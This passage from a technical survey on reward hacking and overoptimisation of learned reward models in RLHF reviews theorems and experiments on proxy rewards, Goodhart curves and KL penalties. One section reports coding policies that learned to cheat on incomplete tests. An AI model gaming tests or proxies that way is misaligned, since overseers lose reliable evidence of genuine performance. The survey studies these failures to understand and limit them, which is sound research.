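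Neither kind of error makes the reward model unhackable. The reward R + c · log π_ref is equivalent to R only if log π_ref is a multiple of R, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This condition fails if two equally good replies to the same prompt have different reference probabilities. A tight KL limit doesn't help, since the gradient argument shows that a reversal exists within any positive limit. Sharing a base model can only change which reversals exist and which of them training is likely to reach.

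### Why equally accurate reward models teach differently

A reward model affects a policy only through the replies the policy produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise for policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises its average score. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's replies to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two replies sampled independently:

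Var(r) = ½ · average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are and how often the policy produces each reply. A reward model can rank every reply correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the replies the policy is likely to write, with large differences only for replies the policy almost never writes. The scores then provide almost no training signal for the policy.

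Their first theorem turns this into a lower bound on training time. Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance under the initial policy. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. When V is low, the gradient is small, and Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly during training.

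A second theorem compares two reward models for the same policy, one that ranks all pairs of replies correctly and one that ranks almost none correctly. The true reward can take arbitrarily long to rise under the accurate model but rise quickly under the inaccurate one, which gives one good reply a much higher score than everything else. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, in which every reply has its own adjustable parameter.

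To test this, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used it as both the initial policy and the starting point for five proxy reward models. They varied the share of training prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own replies (on-policy pairs) rather than replies from an existing dataset (off-policy pairs). They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward model and labelled all the pairs with it. They built a sixth proxy from the gold reward model by shrinking the differences between its scores while keeping their order.

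| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy with low variance raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the trained proxies raised it faster than direct training on the gold reward. After one epoch, the rise in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's replies. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations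 are based on a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, and Razin and colleagues note that accuracy does not always correlate negatively with improvement. With longer training on a proxy, the gold reward also leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

All five trained reward models started from the same model as the policy, so the differences between them come from their training data. By the earlier conversion, their accuracy on the policy's replies corresponds to angles ranging from 61 degrees for the model trained only on on-policy pairs to 74 degrees for the model trained on none. A shared base did not by itself make a reward model reliable on the policy's replies, which counts against the simplest form of the protection hypothesis. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset's replies but not on the policy's worked poorly for training and tended to cause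 reward hacking.

The log-probability error can also create reward variance where the true reward has none. Suppose two replies are equally good, so the true reward gives no reason to change the policy. If the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the error adds a reward variance of about 0.31c², which gives training a clear signal unrelated to quality.

### The better teacher depends on the policy

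The third theorem of Razin and colleagues shows that which reward model teaches faster can depend on the initial policy. Suppose two replies, A and B, are both excellent. One reward model gives A a high score and every other reply the same low score, and another does the same for B. A policy that sometimes writes A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model but can take arbitrarily long to learn from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but almost never A. The theorem compares policies with the same initial true reward, so the difference isn't due to one policy starting out better.

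The theorem means that no ranking of reward models can be right for every policy, but it does not show that the best reward model for a policy has the same base. Sharing a base helps if it makes the reward model distinguish between replies that the policy writes, but slows training if the reward model gives those replies similar scores because both networks represent them in much the same way.

Razin and colleagues tested this by training Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, two based on Gemma and two on Llama models. Different policies gained the most gold reward from different reward models. The least accurate reward model, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every initial policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but this did not lead to a higher gold reward. The results confirm that the pairing of policy and reward model matters,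 but the reward models differed in size and accuracy as well as in their base, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a base model.

### Which errors does training reach?

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which errors in a proxy affect policy gradient training. It analyses a single prompt and a policy that computes each reply's probability from a fixed list of features, with exact gradients and very small steps.

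One of their results supports the protection hypothesis. Suppose the proxy and the true reward differ only on a set Z of replies. Training on the proxy and training on the true reward then produce nearly the same policy up to time T, provided that

π_ref(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ · exp(10B²T)).

Here ε is the allowed difference between the two policies (half the sum of the differences between their reply probabilities), Δ is the largest error, and B is the length of the longest feature vector. Each reply's effect on the gradient is proportional to its current probability, so a rare reply has little influence even when its score is extremely high.

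The condition for this guarantee quickly becomes stricter the longer training runs, though. With B = 1, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the misjudged replies can have a total probability of at most about one in 2 million if training stops at T = 1, and about one in 50 billion if it stops at T = 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training may remain safe for longer, but the theorem guarantees nothing if training continues indefinitely.

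Another result supports the amplification hypothesis. Because a reply's influence grows with its probability, a common reply with a mediocre score can gain probability faster than a rare reply with an excellent score. Shang and colleagues illustrate this with a best reply that scores 1, a mediocre one that scores 0.8, and others that score −1. When the mediocre reply starts out more likely than the best one, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre reply and then stalls. The stall is longer when the best reply's initial probability is lower, and it can be arbitrarily long.

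Training can stall on a poor reply that the policy often gives if the reward model overrates it, even if the score is only mediocre. We would expect such errors if the reward model shares the policy's tendencies. Underrating a reply can help. In the example, when the proxy scores the mediocre reply −1 instead of 0.8, the policy moves directly to the best reply. A reward model from a different family might therefore train the policy better if it happens to underrate the mediocre replies the policy often gives.

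This beneficial error also changes how the proxy ranks policies, because it gives the mediocre reply the same reward as the worst ones. Such a proxy is hackable over all stochastic policies, yet training on it reaches a high true reward sooner than training on the true reward.

Shang and colleagues' experiments support the first result less clearly. They trained four policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families with 13 reward models each and looked for a measure of accuracy that predicts how much the gold reward rises. If errors on improbable replies hardly matter, giving those errors less weight should improve the prediction, but it did not consistently help. The prediction usually improved when they ignored ranking errors in which the worse reply still scored below the policy's average. Even then, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

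### What happens when the families differ

Malik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a mismatch can hurt. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The policy started with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Well-matched reward models of decent quality raised it to about 60.3, the score of a comparison model trained directly on the same preference data. Reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve the policy, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap.

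Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a pretrained base and differ only in their later training, although Malik and colleagues describe this as a difference in lineage. The experiment therefore supports matching the reward model to the policy's exact starting point, and shows that a shared pretrained base is not enough. Performance also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy.

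The mismatch did not have the same effect in best-of-N sampling, where the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the best of N replies. With 113 reward models and N = 16, the correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87. This may be because best-of-16 sampling can multiply the probability of any reply by at most 16, while policy training can raise it much further and so reach replies that the mismatched reward model overrates, which would fit the protection hypothesis. It could also be that the mismatched reward models had low variance under the policy and so gave it little training signal. The benchmark scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

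However, a reward model can still improve a policy from a different model family. Huang and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Training with it and a standard policy gradient method raised the Llama policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a dialogue benchmark, from 22.9% to 28.4%, and the Qwen policy's from 15.5% to 21.9%. The Qwen policy gained slightly more, but the two policies differed in size and initial quality, so the comparison doesn't show that mismatching is better.

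A cleaner test would train reward models from two base models on identical comparisons, then use each reward model to train policies from both base models. If sharing a base model matters, pairs that share one should differ from pairs that don't, even after accounting for the quality of each reward model and policy on its own. Malik and colleagues trained only one initial policy, and Huang and colleagues used only one reward model, so neither experiment allows this comparison.

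### Does a judge prefer its own kind of text?

The amplification hypothesis closely resembles a finding about AI judges, stated in the title of a paper that Malik and colleagues cite, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). If a judge favours text because the text resembles its own, it has something like the log-probability error with a positive c. If the policy also shares the judge's base model, the judge overrates text that the policy already tends to write.

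The evidence that language-model judges prefer their own text applies only partly to learned reward models. Developers ask a judge for a verdict in words but train a reward model on comparisons, and this training may weaken the preference or replace it with another. The preference is also not always an error, since a strong model's replies may be better. Measuring the error would require comparing replies of equal quality.

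Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining share errors, so a policy with that pretraining plausibly shares some of them too. But they compared reward models with each other, and a policy has a different task. Even if two reward models overrate the same summary, a policy with the same base isn't necessarily likely to write it.

### Can the policy represent what the reward model scores?

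Amplification also requires the policy to represent the features that raise its score. Huang and colleagues found that the policy represents information related to the score. The more similar its internal states were for two replies, the closer the replies' scores were. Replies with the same preference label also had more similar states than replies with different labels, especially in the deeper layers.

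They then gave the reward model access to the policy's internal states and kept training a small part of it as the policy changed. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. The resulting policies also improved, and the Llama policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 28.4% to 34.5%. When the reward model received the internal states but wasn't trained on them, it was less accurate than it had been without them, and the resulting policies were about as weak as when random noise replaced the internal states.

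The result supports both hypotheses. The policy contains information about its reward model's scores, as amplification requires, but the reward model can use the same information to interpret the policy's outputs and score them more accurately. The information was also useful across model families, so a policy can represent what its reward model scores highly even when the two have different base models.

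*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that policies can learn such representations during training. The researchers trained coding models on incomplete tests that a program could pass by cheating. In their main model, signs that it could predict what the tests would accept appeared at about step 47, reasoning about how to exploit them appeared at about step 103, and sustained cheating began at about step 164. Checkpoints that rarely cheated but already showed these abilities went on to cheat more. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's internal states reduced the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points.

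The proxy in this experiment was a set of tests, so it had no base model to share with the policy. The result supports the claim that a policy can come to represent its proxy's mistakes, and shows that this doesn't require a shared base model. A policy can still discover features that the reward model overrates during training, though a shared base may give it a head start.

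## Does hard optimisation of learned reward models go as random proxies would predict?

The theorems concern only whether a reversal exists, so they don't predict what happens to the true reward as a policy scores higher on the proxy. A prior over proxies does give such a prediction, and researchers have tested it by optimising reward models much harder than a developer normally would.

### What each kind of proxy predicts

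The simplest way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling. If the proxy is independent of the true reward, the highest-scoring of the n replies is on average no better than a randomly chosen one, however large n is. Training the policy on such a proxy can lower the true reward if independent errors shift probability towards replies that tend to be bad, as in the earlier example with 10,000 rare replies. An independent proxy should therefore bring no average gain in true reward at any stage of optimisation, and may lower it.

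Optimising an informative proxy should raise the true reward. Suppose the true and proxy scores of the reference policy's replies are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Best-of-n sampling then raises the average true reward by ρ times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. For n = 1,000 the expected maximum is 3.24, so a correlation of 0.71 gives a gain of 2.3 standard deviations, while a correlation of 0.01, typical of a random proxy in 10,000 dimensions, gives 0.03.

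In this model the true reward keeps rising as n grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the rate for a proxy that equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normal with mean zero, then

average true reward at proxy score s = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward. Gao and colleagues call the shortfall regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

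The true reward can rise and then fall only if its relation to the proxy changes during optimisation. This can happen if the proxy is reliable on text like its training data and unreliable elsewhere. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score any longer answer higher, including answers far longer than any it was trained on. Optimisation would then make answers fuller at first and later just add padding. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart.

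An early rise in the true reward distinguishes an informative proxy from an independent one. The later fall is weaker evidence of this difference, because optimising a random proxy can also lower the true reward.

### Why a decline can start at a boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how optimising an informative proxy can start to do harm. The visit counts of all possible policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. For a single prompt with three possible replies, the polytope is the triangle of reply probabilities. Optimising a proxy means moving through the polytope in a direction that increases the proxy reward.

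If the angle between the two reward functions is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises until the path reaches a face and can't continue in that direction. The fastest way to raise the proxy is then to move along the face, which may lower the true return.

Suppose the true scores of replies A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 3 and 2. The angle between the two functions is 49 degrees. A policy that starts by giving each reply a third of the time has a true return of 1. Moving along the proxy's direction takes probability from A and gives most of it to B and the rest to C. When A's probability reaches zero, B has 60% and C has 40%, and the true return has risen to 1.4. After that, the only way to raise the proxy return is to move probability from C to B. The path ends with the policy always giving B, and the true return is back to 1.

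The true return can fall along a face only if the angle between the true and proxy rewards is greater than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face (49 and 19 degrees in the example). A proxy close to the true reward is therefore less likely to cause a decline. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. The path bends further from the proxy's direction each time it meets a new face, which makes a decline more likely late in training.

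The KL-regularised optimum never reaches a face, because it gives every reply some probability, but it can follow the same pattern. In the example, with the uniform policy as the reference, its true return rises from 1 to about 1.23 as β falls to about 1.3, then drops back towards 1 as β approaches zero.

### How often did randomly drawn rewards cause a decline?

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in four kinds of small environment: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the system can slip off, trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. In the most common scheme, they drew the reward for each terminal state uniformly between 0 and 1 and the reward for every other state uniformly between −1 and 0. In the cliff grids, the reward for falling was as low as −5, and some of the other grids had a path with zero reward.

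For each environment they drew two reward functions, R₀ and R₁, and set a random share of the entries to zero. R₀ served as the true reward, and ten mixtures of the two served as proxies:

R_t = (1 − t) · R₀ + t · R₁, with t between 0 and 1.

They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, controlled through a bonus for randomness or a similar method. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the true return ended below its earlier peak, usually by a small amount. In a separate set of environments, larger angles between proxy and true reward tended to come with larger drops, as the geometry predicts, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle accounted for about 8% of the variation in drop size.

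The 19.3% figure depends on how the researchers chose the proxies, so it is not an estimate for learned reward models. Mixing R₀ into the proxies guarantees that most of them carry information about the true reward. Even R₁ is not fully independent of the true reward, because both functions reward terminal states and penalise the others. Two reward functions drawn this way have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 before any entries are set to zero, although some of this overlap may not affect how they rank policies.

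Like learned reward models, these proxies are partly right, but their errors are different. Each state's error is drawn separately, so no single bias affects thousands of states at once, as a reward model's bias towards long replies would. The errors are also as large in states that the initial policy visits often as in states it rarely visits, whereas a reward model has training data for only some kinds of text. The experiment confirms that the geometric mechanism operates in many environments, and that even a poor proxy often causes no decline, but we can't infer from it how often learned reward models cause one.

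Karwowski and colleagues also used the geometry to decide when to stop optimising. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, optimisation can safely continue as long as the proxy return gained per unit of distance is at least sin(θ) times the length of the proxy vector. This rule prevented every drop in true reward in their experiments. It also stopped many runs that would have kept improving, and lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. To use the rule on a language model, a developer would need a reliable upper limit on the angle, and benchmarks only estimate the angle for plausible replies.

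### The first curves for language models

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimisation, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a gold reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label pairs of replies, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and tracked the gold reward while optimising against the proxies. All the models belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but later experiments use the same design.

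The gold reward first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The curves fitted two formulas, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning (RL):

R_bon(d) = d · (α − β · d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the RL formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

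Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still held. They chose the RL formula because it fitted best. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy.

For an independent proxy, α and β would both be zero under best-of-n sampling. The measured curves rose clearly, except when the reward models had very little data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance, and optimising them gained little. Of the learned reward models, these most resemble random draws. Beyond that number, more comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less overoptimisation. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead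 of once did not change it.

Larger reward models also did better. In the RL experiments, α was nearly the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, so a larger reward model postponed the decline without making the early gains steeper. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

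For a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, so its effect on the gold reward was the same as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gold reward's smaller initial rise, compared with the proxy's, to regressional Goodhart, and most of its later decline to extremal Goodhart. Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because the gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy reward. But the curves alone don't prove that unfamiliar text causes the decline, since noise with a different distribution could also produce one.

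A similar curve appears with *Direct Preference Optimization* and related methods, which train the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to results from these methods, replacing the gold reward with the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's reply. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the KL divergence.

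### What happens when developers retrain the reward model?

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved away from the training data, retraining it with new comparisons of the current policy's replies should help. If the reward model were a random draw, retraining would only replace one useless proxy with another. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of retraining. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimised a policy against it. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, and the proxies were Pythia models with 70 or 160 million. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

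In the first round, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, becoming negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each round from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold reward even at high KL divergences. The gap between the proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round. Improvements became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

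Of the three ways the researchers tried of using the data, training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so some of the improvement came from having more data. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse. They had as much data as the first reward model, but it came from a policy that earlier rounds had already optimised. This is good evidence that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number, as we would expect of a proxy that is informative near its training data.

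Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or weights gave about the same result as using only the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to training on all the data.

The choice of starting policy mattered more. Policies initialised from the previous round's policy often couldn't recover from early overoptimisation, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a mixture of the old and new weights led to steady improvement, but still did worse than restarting from the original model. So a better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy already trained on a bad one.

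Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining between rounds would add β · d · log k to the gold reward when the same total distance d is split into k rounds, assuming α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds. A second round would add 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd, and a fourth 0.29βd. Wolf and colleagues also found diminishing returns, but their most successful method doesn't test the formula, because it restarted the policy each time and the distances did not add up.

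### Newer and larger models

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with more recent models and a much wider range of data. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and is built on Llama 3.3. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The reference policy, also a Qwen3 model, generated 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, so the researchers could test best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192. They also approximated the KL-regularised optimum by reweighting the same replies.

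The highest gold reward each reward model reached at any n grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between reward models, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. A formula based on log M did almost as well, at 99.0%. The square root of log M had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the gold model's labels were drawn at random as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, which reversed about a third of them.

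The growth is slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies M by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only 40%. Still, there is no reason for an independent proxy to depend on the amount of data at all.

Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which each reply's true reward is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the reference policy is at most

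σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. With no comparisons the bound is zero, as for an independent proxy. For a KL divergence of 8, about that of best-of-8,192 sampling, the bound is 4σ, provided that there are at least 1,500 relevant comparisons (pM). With fewer, the data limits the gain, and further optimisation can't raise the bound.

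In this model, the true reward need not fall once optimisation has used all the information in the data. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that scores each reply at its average true reward given the comparisons, and a reply that never appeared in a comparison gets the overall average. Any policy's average true reward therefore equals its average proxy reward, so optimising the proxy harder can't lower the true reward on average, and the gain levels off. A decline like the one in the earlier experiments means that the reward model gave some replies higher scores than its data justified.

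The experiment tested the reward models on new prompts, where they could only succeed by generalising, so the close fit doesn't prove that the true rewards of real replies are independent of one another. The fit also concerns the height of the peak, not the decline after it. If the gold reward was still rising at n = 8,192, the true peak was higher than the measured one.

### Heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors

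Whether a KL penalty can prevent harm also depends on how common extreme errors are. An error distribution is light-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x falls at least exponentially as x grows, as it does for a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that with light-tailed errors, the optimal policy reaches an arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty weakens. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward while their true reward is no higher than the base model's, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart.

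A calculation shows why the KL penalty fails when errors in the proxy reward have heavy tails. Suppose the reference policy gives the replies with the largest errors once in 10^12 times, and a new policy gives them once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, because the policy still behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-10^12 error is about 7, so the change raises the average proxy reward by 0.007. If the probability of an error larger than x is instead 1/x², a one-in-10^12 error is a million, and the same change raises the average proxy reward by 1,000 while the true reward hardly moves.

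A proxy with either kind of error is hackable with probability one, so the genericity result doesn't help us predict whether a KL penalty will work. We can largely predict that from the tail of the prior.

Kwa and colleagues adapted a discrete optimisation method to measure the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is evidence against the most dangerous kind of prior, although no finite measurement can rule out a heavier tail further out. Kwa and colleagues also warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice.

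Light tails don't rule out an ordinary decline in true reward. In the three-reply example, no error is larger than 2, yet the true return still falls back to its starting value. The proxy scores B too high every time B appears, so the error doesn't average out as the policy concentrates on B. To guarantee that the true reward keeps rising, we therefore need an assumption about how the errors relate to the true reward, as well as one about their size. The measured light tails are compatible with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

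### What a gold reward model cannot show

In the language-model experiments by Gao, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues, the gold reward model is itself a trained network. The table shows how closely the models in each experiment are related.

| Experiment | Gold reward model | Proxies | Policy | Comparisons per proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B, GPT-3 | 3M–3B, GPT-3 | 1.2B and 6B, GPT-3 | up to 90,000 |
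| Wolf and colleagues | 7B, AlpacaFarm | 70M and 160M, Pythia | 410M, Pythia | 1,000–4,000 |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70B, Llama 3.3 | 0.6B–4B, Qwen3 | 4B, Qwen3 | 600–300,000 |

These experiments measure only the proxy's errors relative to the gold model. Suppose people don't care whether a reply is a list, but the gold model adds 0.4 points for lists. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels learns to do the same. If optimisation raises the share of lists from 10% to 50%, the gold reward rises by 0.16 and the experiment records an improvement, though people find the replies no better. If people instead disliked the extra lists, the experiment would still record an improvement.

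The proxy can learn such errors from the gold model's labels, or the two models can share them through pretraining. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. Aouad and colleagues use a gold model from a different family than their proxies, which should reduce the errors shared through pretraining but doesn't affect those in the labels.

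Shared errors make overoptimisation look milder than it is, but other features of the experiments probably exaggerate it. Wolf and colleagues trained their proxies on at most 4,000 comparisons, while developers of current reward models have used millions. A gold reward model can also misjudge the strange text that a heavily optimised policy writes, so its own error may account for part of the measured decline or part of the apparent continued success. The experiments show the shape of the curve much more reliably than the KL divergence at which a real policy would start to get worse.

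Evidence from outside these experiments suggests that the early gain is not just shared error. The well-matched reward models of Malik and colleagues raised Tulu 3's average score on nine tasks, and no reward model computed those scores. There is also outside evidence for harm, since Gao and colleagues, in other experiments on the same kind of task, saw optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

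### Which prediction fits?

The evidence clearly favours the view that learned reward models are informative near their training data and less reliable elsewhere. An independent proxy would not produce the early gains or improve with more comparisons or with comparisons of the current policy's replies. Only reward models trained on very few comparisons behaved much like independent draws. Reward models trained on 600 and 300,000 comparisons are almost certainly both hackable by the strict definition, but optimising the second can produce a much larger gain.

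The evidence for a later decline is good for small reward models and weaker for the largest current ones. In the experiments, larger models and more data postponed the decline, but nobody knows how far this trend continues, especially when human judgements replace the gold model.

It is also unclear what the errors look like after the peak. A reward model might give unfamiliar replies nearly independent scores, in which case a random proxy would describe that region reasonably well. Or it might keep rewarding features, such as length, that used to predict quality. Both would produce a similar fall in the gold reward. One could distinguish them by scoring an overoptimised policy's replies with several separately trained reward models. The other models should overrate those replies too if the errors come from shared features, but give them ordinary scores if the errors are independent.

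## What follows if the proxy is assumed to carry information about the true reward?

A proxy that is independent of the true reward can't produce the early gains that researchers measured when they optimised learned reward models. A more realistic theory assumes that the proxy carries some information about the true reward, and researchers have stated this assumption in different ways. Laidlaw and colleagues require the two rewards to be correlated on the reference policy's behaviour. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, count the bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, limit the share of situations that the proxy misvalues. Depending on the assumption, one can prove that optimising the proxy helps or that it may end in disaster.

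### Correlation on the reference policy's behaviour

Designers usually pick a proxy because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated when people drive normally. But a policy trained on the proxy stops a car on the on-ramp permanently, so highway traffic moves fast while the cars behind the stopped one never arrive.

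They therefore define a proxy by its correlation ρ > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. For a language model, one would sample prompts, let the reference policy reply, and correlate the proxy and true rewards of the replies. Replies that the reference policy rarely gives barely affect ρ, so the proxy can be very wrong about them. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy, so the existence of a misordered pair is not enough to meet this definition.

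A short calculation shows how much the correlation guarantees. Let T be the true reward and P the proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations from its average under the reference policy. Let E = P − ρT be the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. Under the reference policy, E has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − ρ². Under a new policy π, the averages of T and P are the true gain and the proxy gain, so

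proxy gain = ρ · (true gain) + (average of E under π).

The proxy misleads to the extent that π seeks out replies with a high E. Let w be the factor by which π multiplies a reply's reference probability. The average of E under π equals the average of (w − 1) · E under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of w − 1 times the root mean square of E. The mean square of w − 1 is the chi-squared divergence χ², a measure of how far π has moved. It is 1, for example, if π drops half of the replies (by probability) and doubles the probability of the rest. Solving for the true gain gives the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues:

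true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)] / ρ.

The theorem requires that π never gives a reply that has probability zero under the reference policy. With ρ = 0.7 and a proxy gain of 2, it guarantees a true gain of 0.82 at a divergence of 4. Above a divergence of about 7.8, it no longer guarantees any gain, and at 9 the true reward may have fallen by 0.2.

The largest gain that can be guaranteed shrinks as the correlation weakens, despite the division by ρ. The proxy gain can never exceed √χ², so the guarantee is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ². This is 0.41 · √χ² for ρ = 0.7 but only 0.005 · √χ² for ρ = 0.01. Random proxies in 10,000 dimensions typically have a correlation of magnitude 0.01, and the half with a negative correlation fall outside the definition.

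One can sharpen the bound by treating it as a statement about angles. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is ρ, and φ the angle whose cosine is the proxy gain divided by √χ². The same assumptions then imply

true gain ≥ √χ² · cos(θ + φ).

At a divergence of 4, this raises the guarantee from 0.82 to 1.4. Neither version guarantees anything once θ and φ add up to 90 degrees. This condition has the same form as the stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues derived from polytope geometry, with √χ² as the distance travelled.

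### How far the guarantee reaches

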